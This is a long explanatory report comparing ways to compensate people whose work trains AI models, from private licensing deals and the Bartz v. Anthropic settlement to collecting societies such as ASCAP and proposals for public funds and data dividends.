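# Paying Data Contributors or Sharing AI Wealth with Everyone: Licences, Royalties, Data Dividends, Public Funds and Social Insurance Compared

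## Who captures the value of AI, and who can claim a share of it

An AI company trains a model on a novelist's books, a forum user's answers and a nurse's clicks in a hospital's records software, then sells access to the model. The novelist or a publisher holds the copyright in the books. The forum user accepted terms of service years ago that allow the site to license the answers. The nurse has no copyright in the clicks. Most people in these positions have received nothing, and the dispute is about whether they should be paid and whether people who supplied no data should also share in the money.

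Some proposals would pay the people who helped produce the data, through private deals, collective licences, royalties or data dividends (payments to people for their part in producing data, usually split equally or by a rough formula). Others would tax AI income or take a public stake in AI companies, then share the proceeds across the population as cash, public spending or social insurance (publicly run protection such as unemployment benefit). Courts have begun to settle some of the copyright questions, but their rulings on copyright help only people who own one.

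A data contributor is anyone whose work, posts or behaviour ended up in training data, whether or not they hold a legal right in it. A rights holder is the person or company that owns the copyright in a work, often a publisher or platform. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, examined 24 major training-data deals and found that only 7 paid the original creators. In the other 17, the intermediaries kept the money, so News Corp's journalists and Reddit's users got no share of what their work and posts earned.

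### How training uses data

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn a piece of text into a guess at what comes next. Training starts with the parameters set at random. The software takes a passage, computes the probability that the model gives to the word the author actually wrote next (strictly, the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one), and shifts every parameter by a tiny amount in the direction that would have made that word more likely. Then it moves on to more text. In its simplest form the result after T steps is

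θ_T = θ_0 − η (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, η is a small number that sets the size of each step, and g_t is how the model's error on the text at step t changes with each parameter.

The finished list of parameters contains no file of the novel. The novel contributed only a few of the enormous number of adjustments made during training, each spread over all the parameters. The software calculated each adjustment from the parameters as earlier texts had left them, so the novel's adjustments would have been different had it arrived earlier or later. Nobody can identify the novel's part in the model or subtract it. Models can still reproduce some passages nearly word for word, especially those that occur many times in the data. Researchers can also estimate how much particular data affected a model (data attribution), though these estimates are not a record of what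 the data contributed.

Later stages of training use answers that people write, rank or correct. The nurse's clicks are this kind of data, because the log records whether the nurse accepted or overwrote each entry the records software suggested, and so which suggestions were right. Image models usually learn to remove artificial noise from pictures instead, but they are also trained through small corrections to a shared set of parameters.

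### Where the money sits

Value capture is the share of the value a technology creates that a given party keeps as income or profit. Suppose a firm replaces call-centre work that cost it $2 million a year with an AI service that costs $500,000. The firm keeps the $1.5 million difference, at least until competition forces it to lower its own prices. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion. At that ratio, about $240,000 of the AI company's $500,000 would go to whoever supplies the computers.

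Economic rent is narrower, covering only income above what is needed to keep the people and capital behind a product in use. If a chip designer would go on supplying a chip at $10,000 and sells it for $30,000, the other $20,000 is rent. Economists like rent as a tax base because the activity would go ahead even if the rent were taxed. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make this argument for AI and name datasets that nobody can replicate and monopoly profits from a concentrated market as likely sources of rent. They concede that rent is hard to tell from an ordinary return in practice. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.) Profit is only a rough guide to rent. A chip maker's profit includes the reward for years of research that might have failed, while a loss-making company can pay substantial rent to its suppliers or its most sought-after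 staff.

The finances of the two best-known AI labs, the companies that build the models, have become much clearer in 2026. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published OpenAI's audited results for last year. Zitron is a persistent critic of the industry, but the Financial Times verified the documents, and its totals in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) agree with Zitron's. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from a draft of its share prospectus, as reported by Reuters and relayed in *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). For the most recent quarter, OpenAI's figures come from press reports on what it gave investors, collected in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's come from its amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth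 slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, announced its quarterly results on November 17, and its figures come from Xinhua's report *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

| Company | Period | Revenue | Profit or loss | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2025 | $13.07 billion | Operating loss $20.92 billion; net loss $38.53 billion | Zitron |
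| Anthropic | 2025 | Nearly $4.6 billion | Operating loss $8.06 billion; net loss $42 billion | Dina |
| OpenAI | Third quarter 2026 | $10 billion | Adjusted operating loss $10.9 billion | Dina |
| Anthropic | Third quarter 2026 | $17 billion | Operating loss $567 million; net loss $23.3 billion | Nolan |
| Nvidia | Quarter reported November 2026 | $115.8 billion | Net income $65.3 billion | Xinhua |

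The net losses include large accounting charges that were not spending. About $34 billion of Anthropic's 2025 loss reflected the rising value of financing that could later turn into shares, and OpenAI booked a similar charge of $41.55 billion. Operating results are a better measure of what the business costs to run, and on that basis Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter. Excluding share-based pay and some charitable charges, its operating margin was 15%. The two revenue figures are not quite comparable, since Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

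Even so, Nvidia's profit of $65.3 billion for one quarter was more than double the two labs' combined quarterly revenue of roughly $27 billion. Nvidia has many other customers, so this comparison shows where the industry's profit is, but not where the labs' own money goes. Some of that money can be traced. In 2025 OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier, came to $17.2 billion, as Zitron reported, which is more than OpenAI's total revenue. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, and Anthropic has committed about $252 billion to the same three companies for computing over seven to ten years. Part of this spending covers the cost of building data centres, and the accounts do not show how much of it is rent.

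Customers also capture value when labs cut prices, because the money stays with the firms and people who use the models. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, and Dina relays a report that OpenAI also cut prices aggressively.

A charge on the labs alone therefore misses much of the value. It would collect almost nothing at present if it fell on their profits, and if it fell on their revenue, chip makers, cloud firms and employers who save on wages would pay only as far as the labs could pass the cost on to them. Shareholders have also grown rich well ahead of any profits. Anthropic's flotation in November raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and the first day's trading briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic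 shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026), roughly thirty times its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. Investors are paying for profits they expect later, and some of those profits, if they arrive, will be rent.

### Three grounds for a claim

People who want a share of this money argue from contribution (they helped make it), common inheritance (everyone's past work made it) or need (AI leaves them worse off). Many use all three arguments at once, which hides how differently the arguments work.

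A claim based on contribution identifies who owes and who is owed, but the amount is hard to determine. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write AI production as Y = f(K, L, D, A), where output Y depends on capital K (including computers), labour L, data D and technology A. They deliberately leave the form of f open and list measuring data's contribution among the field's unsolved problems. Unlike labour, data is nonrival: any number of computers can use the same text at once without wearing it out. To serve twice as many customers, a lab needs roughly twice the computers and support staff, but no new text. If output doubles whenever K and L double, then paying each computer and each worker what the last one added uses up all the revenue (by Euler's theorem), leaving nothing for D. Payment to data contributors then has to come out of someone's economic rent or higher prices, and contributors usually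 need a legal right or some bargaining power to get it.

The common inheritance argument starts from the fact that most of what a model draws on has no living owner to pay. This includes language, old books, and the accumulated habits of science and law. On this view, everyone has an equal claim, much as Thomas Paine argued about land in 1797. One objection is that steam engines and school textbooks also rested on inherited knowledge, yet nobody proposes a special dividend from textbooks. Defenders can reply that AI companies copy the inheritance wholesale and sell a substitute for the people who maintain it. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. Taken to its conclusion, the argument seems to justify sharing any very large rent, whichever industry earns it.

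A claim based on need depends only on what someone has lost. Such claims fit existing welfare systems, and Korinek and Lockwood point out that demand for retraining and transition support would rise just as payroll tax revenue fell relative to the economy. But need does not determine who should pay. A worker who loses a job to software is no worse off than one who loses it to imports, and it is often impossible to prove which caused the loss.

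An illustrator whose customers now ask an image model for pictures in her style has a claim based on contribution if her pictures were in the training data, though she may have no way to find out. Even then, a fee for each picture copied would not compensate her for lost commissions. Her customers want her style, which copyright does not generally protect and which a model can pick up partly from her imitators. Her lost commissions would count towards a claim based on need, while a claim based on inheritance would give her the same share as her neighbours.

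A call-centre worker who loses her job to AI may be a data contributor even if she never published a word, because call centres record their calls and the recordings may have been used for training. But her employer holds the recordings and would be the one to sign any deal to license them, so her stronger claim is based on need. In the earlier example, the employer kept the larger part of the $2 million that used to go on wages, so a fund that only AI labs pay into would draw on the smaller part.

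A child born after training ended cannot have contributed and has no job to lose yet, so inheritance is the child's only current basis for a claim. The scheme must last for the child to benefit, since a single payment to everyone alive in the year of training would exclude the child. One objection is that the child already inherits the technology itself and may get more from using it than from any dividend, which is a fair point as long as access stays cheap.

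Inheritance is therefore the only ground certain to cover all three people, but it pays them equal sums, which does least for the two who have lost something.

### From the charge to the payment

Any scheme that moves money from AI companies to other people can be described in five steps, though some schemes skip a step. The first is the base, which is what the charge falls on, such as revenue, profit, shares or the number of works copied. The second is collection, which covers who gathers the money and what power they have to make companies pay. The third is the pool, which is the money collected but not yet divided. The fourth is the rule for splitting the pool, and the fifth is the payment itself, which has to reach a person with a bank account, an heir or someone in another country. A private deal between a publisher and a lab has no pool, while a public fund may hold its pool for decades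 and pay out only the returns.

How much each person receives depends heavily on how many people share the money. A 1% charge on the third-quarter revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $270 million. Split equally, that would give each of some 340 million US residents about 80 cents for the quarter, each of a million registered authors $270, or each of 100,000 displaced workers $2,700.

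The two families of proposals differ mainly in the last two steps. Schemes that pay data contributors split the pool by whose material went into the model, or by a proxy for that, so they need to know a lot about the training data and who made it. Schemes that share AI wealth with everyone split the pool by residence or loss, so a tax office or benefits agency can run them without a list of works.

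## What data contributors are paid now: private deals and settlements

AI companies pay for some training data, mostly under private contracts with publishers, platforms and stock-photo libraries. Little of that money reaches the people who made the material. The biggest payout to writers so far comes from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit over pirated books.

### Who gets paid in private deals

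Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026), in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, collected 73 publicly reported arrangements from 2016 to 2025. They coded each for whether public sources confirmed it and whether it involved revenue sharing, recurring payments or litigation. They coded only six as sharing revenue, and found no price for 57. The 15 priced deals without revenue sharing totalled $677.3 million. They found a price for only one of the six revenue-sharing deals, $2,500, and conclude that creators' royalties round to zero.

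The count is more reliable than the comparison of dollar amounts. The $2,500 is one author's payment for one book in a deal by the publisher HarperCollins, so it is not comparable to a total for 15 deals. The $677.3 million also combines one year of Reddit's licence to Google with five years of News Corp's licence to OpenAI, and the News Corp licence makes up more than a third of the sum. Four of the 73 entries are lawsuits. Two of the six revenue-sharing arrangements, run by the AI search companies Perplexity and ProRata, pay news publishers, who need not pass anything on to their reporters. The other four pay individuals: Adobe's stock photographers, ElevenLabs's voice actors, Mubert's musicians and HarperCollins's authors.

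Oderinwale and Kazlauskas's finding that 7 of 24 major deals pay the original creator is also imprecise, because their table marks only nine of the other 17 as paying creators nothing. The rest include three marked unclear, a free public dataset, an $8 billion takeover of a software company and, apparently, the Anthropic settlement, which does pay authors. The two surveys also disagree about the newspaper Le Monde, which Jia and colleagues code as sharing no revenue. Both rely on what companies choose to disclose, and Jia and colleagues warn that their list leans towards large, English-language and American deals. Even so, in both surveys only a minority of deals pay creators directly.

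Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list these terms:

| Material | What the buyer pays | What the creator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Freepik's stock images, about 200 million | About $6 million, or 2 to 4 cents an image | Nothing |
| Independent music tracks | €0.30 to €2 a track | Paid, share not stated |
| Unpublished video | $1 to $4 a minute | Paid, share not stated |
| HarperCollins non-fiction books, sold to Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Half |
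| Reddit posts, sold to Google | About $60 million a year | Nothing |
| Tempus's anonymised patient and genetic data | $200 million over three years | Nothing |

At those rates, a musician with 100 songs would earn between €30 and €200 from each buyer, before any label took its share. Reddit's users get a free service in return for their posts, which is a kind of payment, but most accepted those terms before anyone thought of selling the posts for training.

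Le Monde gives its journalists 25% of its AI licensing revenue from OpenAI and Perplexity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this to union pressure. French law probably helped too, since it already entitles journalists to part of what online platforms pay publishers for news.

Shutterstock, a stock-photo library, has sold data to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple in deals worth at least $25 million each, and pays photographers out of a Contributor Fund. Each photographer's share depends on how much of their material was in the datasets Shutterstock sold. This rule is easy to apply because the library knows which files it delivered, but it ignores how useful each picture was. A thousand near-identical sunset pictures earn as much as a thousand rare medical photographs. Neither survey gives the fraction of the fees that goes into the fund. If pictures sell at about 3 cents each, as Freepik's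 did, a photographer with 1,000 of them could earn at most about $30 from a sale, and only if the library kept nothing.

### The Anthropic settlement

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction authors, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in a federal court in California. The company had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, LibGen in 2021 and PiLiMi in 2022. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the Authors Guild's guide for writers, summarises the rulings. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training a model on lawfully acquired books was fair use, the defence in US law that allows some copying without permission. He refused to extend that defence to the pirated copies. A month later he allowed the three authors to sue on behalf of other rights holders, but only over the piracy. The settlement therefore resolved claims about how Anthropic got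 the books and did not set a price for training on them.

A book qualified if Anthropic had downloaded it from one of the two libraries and it had an ISBN or ASIN, the numbers that booksellers and Amazon use to identify titles. Its copyright also had to be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. The last condition comes from copyright law, which lets a court award fixed damages without proof of loss only for works registered in time. Those damages range from $750 to $150,000 a work when the infringement is wilful.

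*Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic downloaded more than seven million books, and 482,460 works qualified for payment. Some authors received nothing because their publishers had never registered the copyright, though Macmillan offered to compensate its own authors. The registration rule drew objections, but many of the people it hurt had no say in the settlement. *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (Authors Alliance, 2026) notes that the most substantial objections came from outside the class and that the court declined to consider them.

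Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement covers 482,460 works and averages $3,109 a work, about four times the legal minimum and 2% of the maximum. At the maximum, Anthropic would have owed about $72 billion, though courts rarely go that high when so many works are involved. The settlement was equal to about eight days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

The settlement pays the same amount for every title, however many copies it sold. Rights holders had until March 30, 2026 to claim, and they claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of those eligible. The usual rate in class actions is around 10%. Unclaimed money goes to the other claimants. For trade and university press books still under contract, the default is an even split between author and publisher. Authors who hold all the rights keep the full amount. Textbooks have no default, so the split follows the contract, and a court-appointed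 special master decides disputes that the parties cannot resolve.

Many authors resented the even split with publishers. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the publisher Bloomsbury, which had 14,087 titles on the list and stood to collect about $21 million at $1,500 each. A half share is still a larger percentage than the royalty most authors earn on a book sale.

Lawyers for the class in *Bartz v. Anthropic* first sought 20% of the settlement fund, then cut their request to 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, awarded them $101.6 million, or 6.8%. She multiplied the estimated value of their hours, $27.1 million, by 3.75 to reward the risk they had taken. They had asked for a multiplier of 6.92, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Martínez-Olguín approves historic Bartz v. Anthropic Class Action settlement*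 (2026). After fees, expenses and a reserve for running the claims process, about $1.38 billion remained, or $3,127 for each claimed work.

**Approval and payment.** Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Two groups of lawyers appealed over fees in August, and a class member filed a late appeal on August 31 after an unsuccessful objection. In September the parties agreed that the settlement had taken effect, provided that no late appeal went ahead, according to PayAuthors' *Bartz v. Anthropic settlement* (2026). Faisal reports that payments began in the week of November 23, with a first instalment of $2,203.56 per work. The instalment covered only works whose claimants agreed on the split.

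The first instalment was about 70% because Anthropic was paying into the fund in stages, with the last $450 million due by September 2027. Anthropic went public in November, which moved that deadline up to 30 days after the listing, so the rest should follow soon. A novelist who splits the award equally with a publisher gets about $1,564 in total, more than two years after the suit began.

### Where US law stands on training

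Alsup's ruling on training binds only the three named authors, because he certified the wider class only for the piracy claims. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review that ruling. Two other 2025 decisions complicate the ruling. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models hurt their sales. He added that training without permission would often be illegal where a model floods the market with competing works. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected fair use for a start-up that had copied a legal publisher's material to build a rival research tool, though that tool did not generate text. The start-up appealed.

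All three are trial-court decisions, which other judges are free to reject. The Anthropic case was one of dozens that copyright owners have brought, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own suits against the company.

These rulings affect licence prices. Alsup also held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A lab that relies on his ruling needs one copy of each book, at perhaps $20, and has little reason to pay $5,000 for a licence. It might still pay for clean digital files, for the right to show passages to its users, or to avoid being sued before a judge who agrees with Chhabria. HarperCollins made its deal in November 2024, before any US court had ruled on training a language model. If Alsup's view prevails, book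 licences will probably get cheaper, and if Chhabria's does, authors will have training rights to sell.

### Why one person's data earns little

If Reddit passed on all of Google's $60 million a year to 100 million users, each would get 60 cents a year. Google pays Reddit for the whole collection, and a single user has almost no bargaining power. A lab would pay one contributor at most what it would lose without that person's data, which is close to zero when there are millions of similar posts. The lab would lose far more if all those posts were withdrawn at once, so contributors who bargain together can ask for part of that larger amount, if competition law allows it.

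Data is nonrival, so a writer can license the same essay to every lab, which should help sellers, but each lab needs to buy it only once. Buyers also cannot judge a dataset without seeing it, and once they have seen it they can copy it. Sellers therefore depend on intermediaries that buyers trust, and the intermediaries take a cut. Free collections of web pages such as Common Crawl hold prices down further.

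There are also few buyers. OpenAI accounts for 24 of the 73 arrangements that Jia and colleagues list, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity together account for more than 40%. A photographer who rejects one lab's terms has only a handful of others to try, and one photographer's work is worth less to any of them than the legal cost of negotiating a deal.

Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2022), in *Too Much Data*, identify a further reason for low prices. Their model concerns personal data, where selling costs people some privacy. People resemble one another, so a buyer who has your friends' data already knows a good deal about you. Selling your own then gives away little extra, and you will accept little for it. With two people, the price the first will accept is

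p = v × (L_both − L_other)

Here v is the value she places on privacy, L_both is how much the buyer learns about her when both people sell, and L_other is how much it learns about her when only the other person does. Suppose the buyer starts with an uncertainty (variance) of 1 about each person's tastes, and each person's data measures those tastes with noise of equal variance. If the two people's tastes are unrelated, her data reduces the buyer's uncertainty about her by 0.5, and she gets 0.5v. If their tastes have a correlation of 0.9, the other person's data alone reduces it by 0.41. Adding hers brings the reduction to 0.63, so she gets only 0.22v. She has lost 0.63v of privacy, and she would have lost 0.41v even if she had refused to sell.

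The paper concludes that people share too much data at prices that are too low. A market in which everyone sells willingly can leave them worse off than no market. The paper's model deals with lost privacy rather than lost sales, but a novelist is in a similar position. If a lab has already licensed hundreds of other thrillers, withholding hers will not stop its AI model from writing thrillers, so she has little reason to refuse the $2,500.

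Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, ask who should own data. Data is nonrival, meaning many firms can use the same data at once, so society gains when it is shared. Self-driving cars, for example, would be safer if every manufacturer could learn from the others' driving data. Firms that own data tend to hoard it for fear that a rival will use it to displace them, and they may also respect customers' privacy too little. Consumers who own their data weigh their privacy against the money they could earn, and can sell the same data to many firms. In the model, giving ownership to consumers comes close to the best possible outcome.

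That argument supports wider use of data, but it does not show that consumers would earn much from it. Jones and Tonetti leave out the effect that Acemoglu and colleagues study, in which one person's sale of data reveals information about others. Their model also treats all consumers as identical, so it cannot show which people would gain. Ownership gives each contributor the right to refuse to sell, but that right is worth little when enough others agree to sell.

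### Data that commands a high price

Some data is expensive because a lab cannot easily replace it. Mercor, which hires specialists to create training data for AI labs, had annualized revenue of about $450 million in 2025. It pays the specialists by the hour and adds its own charge. A doctor who writes out the reasoning behind a difficult diagnosis has bargaining power because the data does not exist until she makes it and few other people could do the work. Labs also pay more for material used in the later stages of training, where quality matters more than volume. Fresh material is also valuable. Google pays Reddit annually for a continuing feed, and Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year for articles and recipes.

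These prices show only that replaceable data is cheap. The people behind valuable data are not always paid for it. Mercor's specialists sell their labour by the hour and can stop work if the pay is too low, but the lab can keep using what they wrote without paying again. The patients behind Tempus's records get nothing, although the records are scarce and expensive, because Tempus holds and sells them.

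## Collective licensing and the example of music collecting societies

Café owners and songwriters cannot practically negotiate permission and payment for every song a café plays. American songwriters and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) in 1914 to deal with this problem. ASCAP is a collecting society, which licenses the works of many rights holders together, collects the fees and pays them out. People who want AI companies to pay for training data often cite ASCAP as the model, because a novelist alone has little leverage over an AI lab, just as a songwriter alone has little over a radio network.

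Collecting societies took in €13.97 billion worldwide in 2024, 6.6% more than in 2023, according to the *Global Collections Report 2025* (2025) from CISAC, the umbrella body for 228 societies in 111 countries. Music accounted for €12.59 billion, or 90%, of the total (Music Business Worldwide, *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024, up 7.2%, CISAC reports*). The other €1.4 billion came from film, television, drama, literature and visual art. Writers and publishers also have separate societies that license photocopying, but collective licensing of text has always been much smaller than that of music.

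### One year's money at ASCAP

A songwriter or publisher first signs a mandate, a contract authorising the society to license public performances of their songs. ASCAP had 1.1 million members at the end of 2025, including more than 80,000 who had joined that year, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ASCAP paid out a record $1.76bn to songwriters and publishers in 2025*. Its mandates are non-exclusive, so members can still sell licences directly. Under contracts with foreign societies, ASCAP licenses those societies' songs in the United States, and they license the songs of ASCAP's members abroad.

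ASCAP then sells blanket licences, which cover every work it represents for one fee. The price list is called a tariff. A bar pays a flat annual sum based on its size and whether it has live music, while a radio station or streaming service usually pays a percentage of its revenue. The bar's fee is the same whether it plays ten songs or ten thousand, and the owner never has to find out who wrote them. MusicRow's *ASCAP Posts Record Breaking $1.945 Billion in Revenue* (2026) reports that ASCAP took in $1.945 billion in 2025, of which $1.471 billion came from US performances and $474 million from foreign societies.

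Next the society has to work out whose songs its customers played. Streaming services send logs of every track, and television producers file cue sheets that list the music in each programme. For live music, organisers or performers report the set list, which means a lot of paperwork in a large market. The German society GEMA licensed about 870,000 live events in 2025, according to the *total income* page of its annual report, and live music brought in €530 million of its €1.34 billion. Bars that play background music don't report which songs they play. ASCAP divides their fees mostly according to what radio and television played, on the assumption that bars play much the same songs, so some music royalties are already divided using a proxy for actual use.

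A song's royalty from one group of licensees is

r = (1 − c) × F × w / W

Here F is the total fee the group paid, c is the fraction the society keeps for costs, w is the song's weighted number of performances, and W is the weighted total for all songs. The weighting counts a national broadcast for more than a small local one. Suppose a streaming service pays $10 million for a quarter, the society keeps 10%, and a song accounts for one in every 100,000 weighted plays. The song earns $90. ASCAP pays half of each royalty to the writers and half to the publishers, so a sole writer gets $45.

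Finding the owner is often harder than counting the plays. A streaming service knows which recording it played, but this royalty belongs to the people who wrote the song, and there may be six writers with six different publishers. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC), a non-profit, runs a separate US licence for the copies that streaming services make. Its match rate for 2025 averaged 85% at first and 90% after it reprocessed the data, according to The MLC's *February 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026). About a tenth of the money therefore still had no identified owner, even though the services log every stream and The MLC keeps a public database of songs.

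The services also handed over about $424 million in older unmatched royalties when The MLC began work in 2021. If such money goes unclaimed for at least three years, US law lets The MLC divide it among known publishers by market share. The publishers with the largest catalogues then collect most of what the missing songwriters earned.

Costs vary between societies. Spain's SGAE deducted 16.57% in 2025, less than in earlier years, according to CISAC's *SGAE distributed 360 million euros among over 97,000 members in 2025*.

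| Society | Collected in 2025 | Share kept for costs | Paid out in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAP (United States) | $1.945 billion | 10% | $1.759 billion |
| SGAE (Spain) | €393 million | 16.57% | €360 million |
| The MLC (United States) | Not comparable | None, since streaming services cover the costs | $775.5 million |

The SGAE figures do not add up within one year because a society pays out some money it collected earlier. Deductions also accumulate when royalties cross a border. ASCAP passed on about 96% of the money it received from abroad, but the foreign societies had already deducted their own costs. If a song earns €100 in Spain and SGAE deducts its average rate, about €83 reaches ASCAP and about €80 reaches the American writer and publisher.

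ASCAP's payout averages $1,600 per member, and SGAE's averages about €3,700 for each of the 97,415 members who received anything. A typical member gets far less than the average, because royalties follow plays and a small number of songs get most of the plays. According to Spotify's figures for 2024, roughly 1,500 artists each generated more than $1 million in royalties on the service, while the artist ranked 100,000th generated about $6,000. ASCAP also saves money by not paying out the smallest sums. The law professor Matthew Sag (2025) notes in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale* that ASCAP writes no cheque for less than $100 and makes no bank deposit of less than $1.

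### Who keeps the society's prices in check

A radio station can hardly operate without the songs in ASCAP's catalogue, so ASCAP could charge almost anything if the law let it. The US government sued on antitrust grounds, and since 1941 ASCAP has operated under a consent decree, a settlement that a federal court enforces. ASCAP must license anyone who asks and charge similar users similar prices. If the two sides cannot agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets a reasonable one, and the applicant can play the music in the meantime. The decree also lets songwriters license their songs directly, so a broadcaster that dislikes ASCAP's price can go to them instead.

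Most disputes end in a settlement, which the parties negotiate knowing that court could decide the matter instead. Radio Ink's *ASCAP Posts Record Results For 2025 After RMLC Settlement* reported that ASCAP's record year followed a settlement with the radio industry's negotiating committee. In Britain, the Copyright Tribunal can review the terms set by PRS, the British society. German societies must license their catalogue on reasonable terms. A user who disputes the tariff can pay the contested part into escrow and keep using the music while an arbitration board at the patent office, and then the courts, consider the dispute.

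These rules protect users by preventing the society from refusing them a licence. A songwriter who joins ASCAP cannot tell it to license one radio network and refuse another. That matters little in music, where almost every writer wants more plays, but much more for AI, because many authors would refuse to license training at any price, or would license one lab and not its rival.

The decree also bars ASCAP from licensing any right except public performance. Training involves copying a work, which falls under a different right, so ASCAP, though often cited as the model, could not sell a training licence unless the court changed the decree.

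### Three legal forms for AI training

A collective licence for training can take one of three legal forms. A voluntary licence covers only the works of rights holders who have authorised a collecting society to act for them. Under an extended collective licence, the law extends the society's agreement to non-members unless they opt out. A statutory licence is permission granted by law. A public authority sets the payment, and rights holders cannot refuse.

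| Form | Who can refuse | Who sets the price | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Any rights holder, by not joining | The society and the AI company, often with a tribunal in reserve | Everyone who has not joined |
| Extended | Any rights holder, though non-members must act to get out | The society and the AI company, on behalf of non-members too | Owners who never hear of the licence and so never claim |
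| Statutory | Nobody | A public authority | Owners who do not register or whom nobody can find |

None of the three pays people who hold no copyright, such as the nurse and the call-centre worker.

### Voluntary licences on offer

Collecting societies have begun to sell AI licences, and *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a two-part article on the copyright blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, lists three. In September 2025 the Swedish music society STIM announced what it described as the first collective AI licence for music. The licence's first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up, and its terms require software that estimates which songs influenced each output. The Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses text in the United States, also has a collective AI licence. Its first AI terms, in 2024, covered use inside a customer's own company but not training a model for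 sale to the public. The Copyright Licensing Agency, the British equivalent for books, journals and magazines, has announced a licence for training generative AI.

GEMA set out its own licence model in September 2024, under which providers of AI music generators would pay 30% of their net income plus a share of what the generated music later earns. GEMA also sued OpenAI over song lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce, and a Munich court found in November 2025 that a model's memorisation of text can infringe copyright.

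Collecting societies in Europe still rarely license works for AI training, according to a 2025 Council of the EU questionnaire reported by Wolters Kluwer. By contrast, a British Film Institute study counted more than 79 individual deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. Individual deals suit AI companies with the money and lawyers to negotiate them, so a small developer would benefit more than OpenAI from a single licence at a published price.

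One reason for the gap is that an AI company in Europe can often train without a licence. The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows commercial text and data mining, which is automated copying for analysis, unless the rights holder has opted out. Lawyers generally take this to include AI training, though the EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on it. AI companies therefore have no reason to pay for works whose owners have not opted out. Opting out is difficult because there is no standard format and many web crawlers ignore opt-outs. Some societies have therefore opted out on their members' behalf, as France's music society, SACEM, did for its whole catalogue in 2023.

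Voluntary licences also have incomplete catalogues. Small and independent creators often do not know about a licence or lack the time to join, and a lab that buys one still has to worry about rightsholders who have not joined. The large publishers whose works a lab most wants can sell licences directly to the lab. *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing*, from the European digital-policy think tank Open Future, calls it optimistic "at best" to promote voluntary licences without addressing this difference in power.

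Lawmakers can make a voluntary licence harder to avoid. *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025) explains that a school in Britain may copy some extracts under an exception in copyright law, but only when no licence is available. Once the school knows that a collecting society offers a suitable licence, it has to go to that society. A similar rule for AI training would still allow free use where no society offered a licence, while giving creators a reason to organise.

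### Bargaining jointly under antitrust law

Voluntary licences are weak in the United States partly because rights holders cannot lawfully jointly refuse to license their work. A blanket licence involves joint pricing, which courts tolerate within limits. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the Supreme Court declined to treat such a licence as automatically illegal price-fixing, partly because no single songwriter could license the whole catalogue and because members remained free to license their own songs.

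Neither excuse would apply to an agreement among novelists never to license a book for less than $5,000. Courts normally treat such an agreement between competing sellers as illegal under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, even if the price is fair. A separate exemption lets employees bargain through a union, but it does not cover most authors, illustrators and photographers because they are self-employed.

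An antitrust exemption would let a defined group of rights holders negotiate together and, if talks failed, withhold their works together for a set period. The right to withhold matters most because a lab can easily do without any one writer's work. Under current law, a US society can offer a lab its whole catalogue, but the lab can reject the price and make separate deals with the members it most wants.

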